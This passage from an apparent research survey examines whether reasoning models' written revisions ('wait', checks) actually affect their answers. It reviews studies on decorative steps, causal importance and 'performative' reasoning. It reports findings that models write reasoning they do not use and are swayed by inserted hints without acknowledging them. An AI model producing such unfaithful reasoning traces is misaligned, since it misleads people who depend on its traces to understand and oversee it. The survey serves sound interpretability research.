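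A trace counted as containing a "shift" only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and the model then changed its plan, for example by switching methods or rejecting a candidate answer. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o read the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning to judge whether the plan had changed. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, while any two annotators agreed only about 70% of the time. By this measure, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift.

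d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for something rarer. For a given problem, let $P_k$ be the share of correct answers at checkpoint $k$, $s_k$ the share of traces with a shift, and $P_k^{\text{shift}}$ the share of correct answers among traces with a shift. An aha moment occurs at checkpoint $k$ if

$$P_i < \delta_1 \ \text{ and } \ s_i < \delta_2 \ \text{ for every earlier checkpoint } i, \qquad P_k^{\text{shift}} - P_k > \delta_3.$$

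An aha moment requires that the model has consistently failed the problem and rarely changed course on it at earlier checkpoints, and that its attempts that change course now do better than its attempts overall. All three thresholds default to 1/8. With eight attempts per checkpoint, a single earlier correct answer or change of course therefore rules out an aha moment.

These events made up 1.79% of the smallest model's traces, but they are rare almost by definition. The definition excludes any model that already habitually revised before training, as base models do. It also describes a change between checkpoints, whereas the dispute about R1-Zero is about what happens within a trace.

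One published example is a convincing case of useful revision. The problem is to find the minimum of $\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{4}{c} + \frac{16}{d}$ for positive numbers that add up to 1. In one of eight attempts, the model concluded that the sum was infinite, noticed that this gave no finite minimum, switched to another inequality, and reached the correct answer, 64. It was the only correct attempt at that checkpoint.

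Another example raises doubts about the scoring. The correct answer is 27, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in an equation that reduces to $12x^3 + 14x^2 - 1 = 0$. The paper counts the shifted trace as correct but gives that trace's answer as −1/27.

### Why the pooled gap is misleading

The headline comparison pools the smallest model's traces from all three tasks. Only 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without one. The results by task look very different.

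| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Correct with a shift | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | about 55,300 | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifted traces come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves whether or not it changes course. The scoring is also strict, since the model has to give the shortest solution, and the alphabetically first one if there is a tie.

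If shifted traces had been as accurate as unshifted traces on each task, about 5.2% of the shifted traces would have been correct. So about 11 of the 14 percentage points in the pooled gap arise because the shifts are concentrated in a puzzle that the model cannot solve.

Even without Rush Hour, shifted traces were correct less often than unshifted ones (15.0% versus 27.9%), and this difference comes from mathematics. On crosswords, shifted traces were more accurate, but there were few of them, and the advantage was not statistically significant once the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

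They made the same adjustment for mathematics, using a regression with problem fixed effects, which give each problem its own baseline. A model probably changes course more often on hard problems, so part of the raw gap might reflect difficulty. The adjustment cut the gap from 18 points to about 8. The gap fell from 38 points to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18 to 5 for Llama.

### Causing failure or marking it

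A gap of 8 points on the same problem still doesn't show that revising does harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 60 attempts it makes no mistake and answers correctly. In the other 40 it makes a mistake, and in 10 of these it notices and changes its method. Of those 10, 3 end in a correct answer. The attempts where it changes its method are then correct 30% of the time (3 of 10), and the rest 67% of the time (60 of 90). Yet revising raises the number of correct answers from 60 to 63.

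The detection rule makes this kind of selection likely. If a model substitutes its answer back into the equation and finds that it works, the trace contains no shift, because the plan has not changed. Successful checks of correct work therefore count towards the accuracy of traces without a shift, while the shifted traces are mostly ones where the model abandoned something it had written.

Revising may also have done some harm in these experiments because of the length limit. The models had at most 750 tokens per mathematics problem, so a model that abandoned its method halfway could run out before reaching an answer.

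The strongest evidence against the usefulness of shifts is that they became neither more frequent nor more helpful over training. We would expect at least one of these changes if reward had been strengthening shifts because they led to correct answers. However, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose by only 4 points in 1,000 steps, so the training had little effect of any kind. R1-Zero started from a far more capable base model and trained for ten times as many steps, and its use of "wait" spiked only after step 8,000.

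To test whether shifts cause failure, researchers would have to continue the same unfinished trace several times, letting the model revise in some continuations and preventing it in others, and compare the answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not do this, so their evidence that shifts are a sign of trouble is stronger than their evidence that shifts are useless.

### The figures for R1

The study also found that R1 itself was correct less often on MATH-500 in traces with a shift (20.4%) than in traces without one (54.3%). Relying on these figures would be unwise.

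The paper's shift rates are inconsistent. According to its text, R1 changed course in 0.00% to 0.25% of its MATH-500 traces, depending on the temperature, but the tables give 4.70% to 5.17%. The rates for GPT-4o also differ, as do those for the smallest Qwen model, which changed course in 11.4% of Rush Hour traces in the main results but 0.26% in a robustness check at the same temperature.

R1's accuracy is also implausibly low. In the hybrid-model experiments described earlier, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to copy R1's traces scored 94.0% on the same test. A limit on response length could explain the difference. R1 received the mathematics prompt, which specifies a "hard cap" of 750 output tokens, but the paper does not say whether R1's output was cut off at that length.

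R1 usually writes much more than that. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that it averaged 1,388 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with no length limit. MATH-500 is harder, so a cap of 750 tokens would often have stopped R1 before it reached an answer. The judge's limit of 4,096 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, would also have hidden many of R1's revisions, which tend to come after it has worked through the problem once.

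### R1's repeated rechecking

Marjanović and colleagues describe a regular structure in R1's traces. R1 restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, and then reconsiders it in a series of cycles that often open with "wait" or "alternatively". Some cycles try a new approach, but many go back over something R1 has already checked, which the researchers call "rumination".

In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and "half that much white fiber". R1 calculates a total of 3 bolts, then rechecks what "half that much" refers to three times and reaches the same interpretation each time.

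Rechecking can also cast doubt on a correct answer. One MATH-500 problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then fixes Pierre's seat and gets 240, because it counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. Adding the seatings with Rosa or Thomas in the middle would have given 720 and confirmed the first answer. Instead R1 tries to determine which result is correct, gets 240 again in its thirteenth cycle, and arrives at 480 in its twentieth.

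Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by how often R1 repeated the same sequence of five words, and found that it repeated itself more on harder problems. On three mathematics tests, its wrong answers came from longer traces on average than its correct ones, and there was some evidence that those traces were more repetitive. They also had R1 attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems fifty times. Accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell.

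They suggest two reasons for the fall. R1 may start down the wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the correct answer, wrongly reject it, and give another. Revising would have done harm only in the second case. Length is ambiguous in the same way as shifts, since a trace may be long because the attempt was already failing.

Their most informative experiment avoids this problem with forced answering, which means cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. The researchers stopped R1 after a fixed number of tokens, from 64 to 1,024, on the GSM8K problems, and could cut its output by nearly half without a substantial loss of accuracy. Much of R1's rechecking on these easy problems therefore did not improve its answers. The experiment does not show what rechecking does on hard problems, where there are more mistakes to find.

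### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that revises needs some ability to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Wu, Li and colleagues (*Aha Moment Revisited*, 2025) tested this ability in five models that handle images and text and were trained with reinforcement learning. Each model answered each question four or eight times. The researchers then chose a final answer either by majority vote or by showing the model its own answers and asking it to pick the best.

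They repeated this for two test sets, and the majority vote was more accurate in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, test set and number of answers. In the worst case, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 48.3% on geometry questions by majority vote and 23.5% when it picked an answer itself, well below the 44.2% it scored by answering once. The researchers attribute such losses partly to models that answered the question again instead of judging the answers.

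The models also did not seem to check their answers against the image. Wu and colleagues had them pick an answer with and without the image, and hiding it helped in 10 of the 20 combinations, hurt in 9, and made no difference in one. A model that compared its answers with the image should do clearly worse without it.

The same study's evidence on "aha moments" is less clear than its conclusion that they do not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini flagged answers that contained backtracking or verification. Flagged answers were more accurate than the model's answers overall for three of the five models and less accurate for the other two, by about 5 points at most. Wu and colleagues reported the accuracy of flagged answers only for whichever method of choosing answers gave the best result, and did not report the accuracy of unflagged answers. These figures suggest that such passages make little difference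 either way.

Correcting a mistake halfway through a solution differs from picking among finished answers, because a contradiction in the written steps can show exactly what went wrong. Still, a model that cannot identify its own best answer has little basis for deciding when to abandon one.

### A revision that someone else starts

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried making their models reconsider. After a first attempt at each question, they queried the model again with the same settings and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On crosswords it rose by less than half a point, and on Rush Hour it stayed close to zero. On mathematics, the sentence also helped the larger Qwen model but hurt Llama. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's counts of answers that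 changed.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the added sentence | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt, since sampling is random. But random changes would cancel out on average, so they don't explain the gain of 8.4 points.

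The sentence itself may have helped, or the model may have benefited from reading its first attempt or from having more room to write. The researchers did not report a second attempt with a neutral sentence, which would have helped separate these possibilities. They tried three other wordings, but all of them told the model that its reasoning was or might be wrong. Their description leaves it unclear whether the model could see its first attempt. If it could not, it had nothing to revise and was solving the problem afresh after an odd opening.

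The researchers, not the model, made the decision to reconsider, because they added the sentence to every question whether or not the first answer was wrong. The model still did the work that followed, including finding the mistakes in the answers it corrected. Similarly, a writer who finds a mistake after an editor asks for another look has corrected it, but has not shown that they would have noticed it unprompted.

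The sentence helped most on questions where the model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy averaged over the whole response. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 35.1% in the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, and from 35.9% to 41.8% in the rest.

The smallest model's own changes of course did not follow this pattern. On mathematics, they were less common in traces with high entropy. In the most uncertain fifth, traces with a change of course were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, though the difference was not significant after adjusting for each problem. The model could benefit from reconsidering, but it did so less often on the questions where it stood to gain most. However, entropy was averaged over the whole response, so it doesn't measure how certain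 the model was when it wrote "wait", which is what we would need to know to tell whether a revision responds to the model's own doubt.

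## Whether the written steps are used to reach the answer

Comparing accuracy with and without revisions doesn't show what any one revision did, because a model may write a check and answer correctly when it would have answered correctly anyway. Researchers test whether the written steps affect the answer mainly by stopping the trace early or altering a single step.

### Stopping the trace early

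Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use forced answering at every point of a trace. Suppose a model writes a trace of $T$ tokens and then gives the answer $y$. Let $p_k$ be the probability that it gives $y$ if it has to answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of the reasoning is

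$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(p_k \,\|\, p_T\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution has two outcomes, $y$ and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when $p_k$ equals $p_T$, to 1, when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

In the earlier invented trace about $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{3 + x}} = x$, for example, the model squares, answers 0, substitutes the roots back in, and ends with 1. Suppose the two halves of the trace, before and after the "wait", are equally long. If the model had to stop in the first half, it would answer 1 with probability 0.2, and in the second half with probability 0.9. The divergence between 0.2 and 0.9 is about 0.40, so the causal importance is half of that, 0.20. If the model would have answered 1 with probability 0.9 from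 the first token onwards, the causal importance would be 0, and the substitution would have been a performance with no effect on the answer.

The score also depends on where in the trace the probability jumps. If it jumped a tenth of the way through and the model spent the rest of the trace rechecking, the score would be only 0.04, even though the opening steps were essential. A low score on a long trace therefore may not mean that the written steps went unused.

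The other measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. A trace that contains the factorised quartic and a test of each root would probably score 1, while one that contains only a plan to solve the equation and discard false roots would probably score 0. Sufficiency doesn't measure whether the model used the steps, since a model could write out a complete solution without relying on it.

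### What reward did on forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can grade. The tasks include rotating a grid of numbers, solving small sudokus and finding points in a triangle. They used GRPO with a prompt very close to R1-Zero's and rewarded only the final answer.

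Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the trace short made almost no difference to the answer. Reward on outcomes made the model use its reasoning more on some tasks and less on others.

Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks that scored high on these measures before training tended to score high afterwards (the correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), and those that started low usually stayed low. This fits the earlier evidence that reward mostly selects among patterns a model already has.

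The most convincing result holds even if neither measure is a good one. Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks, telling it to answer directly without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate on average than the one trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, it was about 18 points more accurate. Forced answering is open to the objection that the model has never practised answering early, which also applies to the loan-approval experiment. That objection doesn't apply here, because the second model was trained only to answer directly.

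On those low-scoring tasks, the text fits the definition of a learned performance well. On a sudoku, the trained model writes that it "will deduce the missing numbers" from the rules, and then it answers. On futoshiki, a similar puzzle, a Llama model of similar size ended training with a trace that consisted of "reasoning process here", the placeholder in the prompt's format description. The traces that Yu and colleagues print are mostly short plans, with few or none of the second thoughts that started the argument about R1-Zero. Their results are evidence that a model rewarded on outcomes can write reasoning it doesn't use to reach its answer, but they are much weaker evidence about whether long traces full of "wait" also go unused.

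Model size and task difficulty both limit the claim. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model had higher sufficiency on more of them, though its causal importance stayed near zero on some. In the smallest model, tasks with longer traces had higher causal importance (a correlation of 0.7). When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. R1-Zero trained on problems closer to the MATH problems than to grid rotation, so it may well have learned to use its written steps more.

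A model can use its written steps to reach an answer even when those steps are wrong. In the example trace from the MATH run, the model has to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with area 4.5. The trained model derives a contradiction, ignores it, and decides that the region is a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The triangle's area is also 4.5, so the answer earned full reward. Kambhampati and colleagues found a similar pattern in their work on mazes.

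Two other groups trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with opposite results. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) applied R1-Zero's setup to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model learned to list attempts and mark each one either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. These checks are probably not just decoration, because the model has to stop searching at the right attempt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on the same game wrote a single incorrect equation, $261 + 278 - 229 + 194 = 406$ (the sum is 504), and then dozens of closing tags. When the researchers forced a model at this stage to write more, its reasoning was incoherent and contradicted its own answer.

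### Paying for reasoning

Yu and colleagues found two ways to get the model to use its text. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model to copy a few traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which they had asked to explain its steps as a teacher would. These examples left out the final answers. The reinforcement learning then rewarded only answers, as before.

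| Traces copied first | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 30% without any copying and finished between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

Their other remedy, which needs no examples, added one of the two scores to the reward, so that a response earned credit for a right answer and more for a trace that mattered to the answer or that GPT-4o-mini could follow. Training on either score tended to raise the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with reward on answers alone. Because models might have raised their sufficiency just by restating the question in the trace, Yu and colleagues also scored the traces after deleting every paraphrase of the question, and still found gains.

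Adding a separate reward for using the written steps makes them affect the answer, which is one mark of deliberation of one's own. But such deliberation also persists because it helps to get things right, while this habit persists because it is rewarded separately. The model was about as accurate without it. It is in a similar position to a pupil who can do a sum in her head but writes out the working because the working earns marks. A further problem is that if she is marked on how much her answer depends on the written working, she can do well by becoming bad at mental arithmetic.

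The reasoning habit copied from o3-mini seems less like the model's own, but it fits the working definition better. After the copying ended, training rewarded only right answers, and the causal importance of the steps did not collapse as it had without copying. The model kept using the steps while its accuracy rose past the level it had reached without them, most likely because the steps were helping. But the copied traces may also have taught the model a better method for the tasks, which would raise accuracy by itself.

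A further test would be to remove the added reward for using the written steps and continue training on final answers alone. If the model kept using the steps, the reward would have worked like a teacher requiring written working, which some pupils come to need for harder problems. Yu and colleagues do not report trying this.

The sufficiency reward also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. One model trained with it had to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. In its trace, the model works out that each of the two possible patterns needs 10 swaps, but then answers −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

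### Changing one step at a time

Causal importance gives one number for a whole trace, so it can't measure the effect of a single step, such as a "wait". In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step separately. They make the model answer immediately after a step $s$ and record the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives after its full trace. Then they shift each number in the step by 1, 2 or 3 and repeat the measurement with this altered step $s'$. If a step has no numbers, they delete it instead.

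They do this in two settings. With the earlier working intact, the difference between $s$ and $s'$ measures whether the step is necessary. In the second setting they shift the numbers in all the earlier steps too, and the difference measures whether the step is sufficient, meaning that it can lead the model to $y^*$ without good support from the rest. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

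$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big),$$

where $C$ is the earlier working and $C'$ is the altered version of it.

In this invented example, a floor has 12 rows of 15 tiles. The model writes that $12 \times 15 = 180$ and then checks this by adding $150 + 30 = 180$. The table gives the probability that it answers 180 if it has to answer straight after the check.

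| | Check as written | Check with altered numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier working intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Earlier working altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is half of 0.62, or 0.31. The bottom row shows that the model falls back on the check when the rest is wrong. From the top row alone, we would have concluded that the model doesn't use the check.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH dataset, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the traces for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by copying R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one trace,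 a model calculates the side of an octagon as $10\sqrt{2} - 10 \approx 4.142$ and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait", computes the same expression to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again.

These models have had several kinds of training, and some learned their reasoning style by imitation, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of rewarding final answers. They do show that larger models also write steps they don't use to reach the answer.

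The researchers then deleted the decorative steps, the lowest-scoring half, from Nemotron3-Super's traces and asked for the answer. Accuracy barely fell, but it dropped quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because later steps tend to score higher and a late step often states the answer, so the model may only need to copy it. The deleted steps could still have helped the model write that late step.

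Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up experiment. They fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed, then had it solve new problems by itself. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its traces shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens (the paper reports a 66% cut, but that is the share that was left). On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%, also with shorter traces. The experiment is close to the retraining test Biddulph proposed for vestigial reasoning, and by that test a good part of the text was unnecessary.

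### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Some checks don't affect the answer because the model doesn't need them. Others are correct and needed, but the model doesn't use them. Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where the earlier steps were wrong, a later check was correct, and the model still gave a wrong answer.

They had already extracted a direction in the model's internal activations by subtracting the average activations of steps that scored 0 from those of steps that scored at least 0.9. Adding this direction to a step should make the model rely more on that step. To test this, they took problems the model had answered correctly despite altered numbers in one step, and added the direction to that step. On one set of competition problems, this made 55% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's right answers wrong, compared with 4% for a random direction of the same size, apparently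 because the model had begun to rely on the altered numbers.

Adding the direction to the ignored checks led the model to the right answer in at most about 51% of cases. The figure was zero before the intervention because the test used only cases the model had got wrong. However, a random disturbance might also have corrected some of these answers. In a related test, which pushed models to disregard a misleading step, a random direction corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems. The 51% is therefore hard to interpret without a similar random-direction comparison.

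Even so, the result suggests that a model can write a correct check, have it available as input, and still answer as if it weren't there. If activations at that step determine whether the model uses the check, then a check in a trace is poor evidence that the model checked anything. In these cases the researchers made the model use its check, much as adding "Wait" to a model's text can make it reconsider.

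### Checks that find nothing wrong

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the share of decorative steps that recent models can produce "substantially performative and redundant" reasoning. But a step that has no effect on the answer isn't necessarily performative. Someone who goes back to the kitchen to see whether the stove is off, and finds that it is, has made a real check even though it changed nothing, because they would have acted differently if the stove had been on. Likewise, a model's check of a correct line should leave the answer unchanged.

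Most of the checking in reasoning traces doesn't change the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each candidate answer in a trace and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. If a step is useful only when it changes the answer, few of these reflections are useful.

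But a habit of checking can be worthwhile even if almost every check has no effect. Qwen3-8B, one of the eight models, scored 84.7% with unlimited reflection and 80.9% when the researchers stopped it at its first candidate answer. About 19% of its first answers were wrong, and reflection corrected a net fifth of them. Reflection used roughly 30% of the tokens, which is a lot for a 3.8-point gain, but it did improve accuracy.

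Checks are better tested on answers that contain mistakes, and there the evidence favours the performance view. The 90% includes reflections that confirm wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two chat models on Qwen3-8B's traces and found that when one candidate answer was wrong, the next was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on more examples of successful correction did not raise that figure. Reward on outcomes also did little to improve the ability to catch mistakes. In two models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1.

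### How far altering the context helps

The second setting in the True-Thinking Score partly answers the stove objection. Zhao and colleagues change the earlier numbers and test whether the check then affects the answer, so a check does not count as decorative merely because it confirmed a correct result. The check in the tile example had only done that, but it affected the answer once the numbers were changed, and it scored well.

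Another limitation is that the researchers alter the earlier working but keep the check the model wrote for the correct version. The model then reads that $12 \times 15$ is 182 and, a line later, that the check gives 180, and it has to choose between them. This tests whether the model relies on its checks, but not whether, in real use, a model that had written 182 would go on to write a check that exposes the mistake.

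Very different situations can also produce the same low score. If the bottom row of the tile table had been 0.10 and 0.10, because the model ignored its check and followed the altered working, the score would be 0.01. It would also be 0.01 if the row had been 0.98 and 0.98, because the problem was easy enough for the model to work out 180 from the question whatever the trace contained. In one published example of a decorative check, Nemotron3-Nano verifies that a trigonometric expression simplifies to $\cot x$, and altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion in either setting. The model may disregard verification, or the identity may be trivial for it.

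A more informative test is to insert a mistake and let the model continue freely. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason by copying R1. They inserted a smaller model's wrong solution into the trace and left the trace open so the model could correct it. Accuracy fell steeply. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the wrong solution helped a good deal, but accuracy stayed far below what the models achieved when they solved the problems from scratch. The test is harsh because each inserted solution was complete and ended in a confident final answer. Still, a model that checked its work effectively should recover more often.

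### Letting the model continue

Both scores are measured by forcing the model to answer early, which biases them in different ways. The unfamiliar demand would probably make the model's early answers worse, which raises the causal importance score, so the low scores that Yu and colleagues report are more trustworthy than the high ones. For checks, forced answering tends to make them look less useful than they are, because a line such as "that doesn't match" contains no answer and helps only if the model can write what comes next.

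Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had the model continue 50 times from each step of a trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's effect, which they call its advantage, is the change in that proportion once the step is included. Unlike the advantage in GRPO, it has a separate value for each step.

The paper's best example is two lines from a trace about a geometry problem. In one, the model writes that maybe it "made an error in the problem setup" and should check again, and in the other, that maybe the error is in the coordinates of point A. Both lines look like the same habit of self-checking, but the first made no difference to the chance of reaching the correct answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

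Steps that affected the answer were generally rare. In Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, about 1.8% of steps changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Expressions of doubt and self-checks were uncommon in that model, but in correct responses they were the types of step most likely to affect the answer. Similarly, *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1, sentences that plan or express uncertainty had more influence than sentences that calculate. This is the best support in this literature for the view that some revisions are real deliberation, because if "wait" were only a phrase that had accompanied reward in training, we would not expect it to be among the steps that most affect the answer.

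Du and colleagues point out that a step with zero measured effect may be either redundant or reliable. They describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its trace. A line that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, and a mistake in it might have led to a wrong answer, but its measured effect is zero because the model was always going to get the answer right.

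Another advantage of free continuation over altering numbers is that the model only reads text it might have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on decision-making tasks in *Thought Branches* and found that artificial edits to a trace had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. If that also holds for mathematics, some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative may have scored low because of the editing.

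Edits to the reasoning can also have large effects. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, including R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge the influence. So what is in a large model's trace does affect its answer. This somewhat eases the concern that Yu and colleagues' experiments used small models, though being swayed by an inserted hint differs from using a check the model wrote itself.

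Readers are unlikely to be able to tell useful checks from useless ones by their wording. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, and even the best did only slightly better than chance. Training models for this task helped with traces that ended in a wrong answer. On correct traces, for problems like those in their training, the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

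## Whether revisions follow the model's own confidence

If a model's revisions are its own deliberation, it should write "wait" more often when it is unsure of its answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's measure of uncertainty was too coarse to test this. Boppana, Ma and colleagues tracked confidence step by step in two much larger models, a later version of R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater* (2026).

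### Three readings of an unfinished trace

They used four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux contains exam questions on 57 subjects, and most of the questions mainly require recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, the researchers used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

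- A probe took the model's activations up to that point and gave a probability for each option.
- Forced answering made the model pick a letter at that point.
- An outside reader, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, saw only the text so far. It named the option the model seemed to have chosen, or answered "N/A".

The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. A simpler probe that used one token at a time was right about 32% of the time on MMLU, barely better than a probe trained on random labels (28%). The probe that combined tokens was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. R1 therefore doesn't seem to represent its answer in the same form at every token.

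Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or forced answering can predict the answer well before the outside reader can. To put a number on this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rises along the trace:

$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the slope of a method's accuracy and "Monitor" is the outside reader. They calculated the difference in each twentieth of the trace and averaged the results.

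Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace while the reader's rises from 20% to 95%. The text adds a lot to what the reader knows but little to what the probe can already detect, so the measure is high. If both rise from 30% to 95%, the measure is zero.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
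| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's scores differ so much because the model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question at once. The probe does well from the start and has little room to improve, while the reader has to wait until the text reveals a choice. On GPQA, all three methods start much lower and improve together as the model reasons. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS.

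An early-stopping test supports the MMLU result. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

The measure has some weaknesses. It compares rates of change, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. The instructions also told the reader to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. Part of the gap on MMLU may therefore come from text that doesn't yet state an answer, rather than text that falsely presents the model as undecided. The probe is also less accurate on GPQA because the researchers trained it on MMLU. But forced answering, which needs no training, gives the same contrast.

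How early the probe can predict the answer also depends on model size. On the same MMLU questions, it could predict the full R1's answer early in the trace, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, its accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since one model may have to work through a question that another can answer from memory.

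### A question R1 knew and one it got wrong at first

Boppana and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of R1's traces, both from MMLU. In one, an example of what they call performative reasoning, R1 is asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gives option B more than 90% probability before R1 has written anything. R1 then writes that it needs to "recall" the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence doesn't change.

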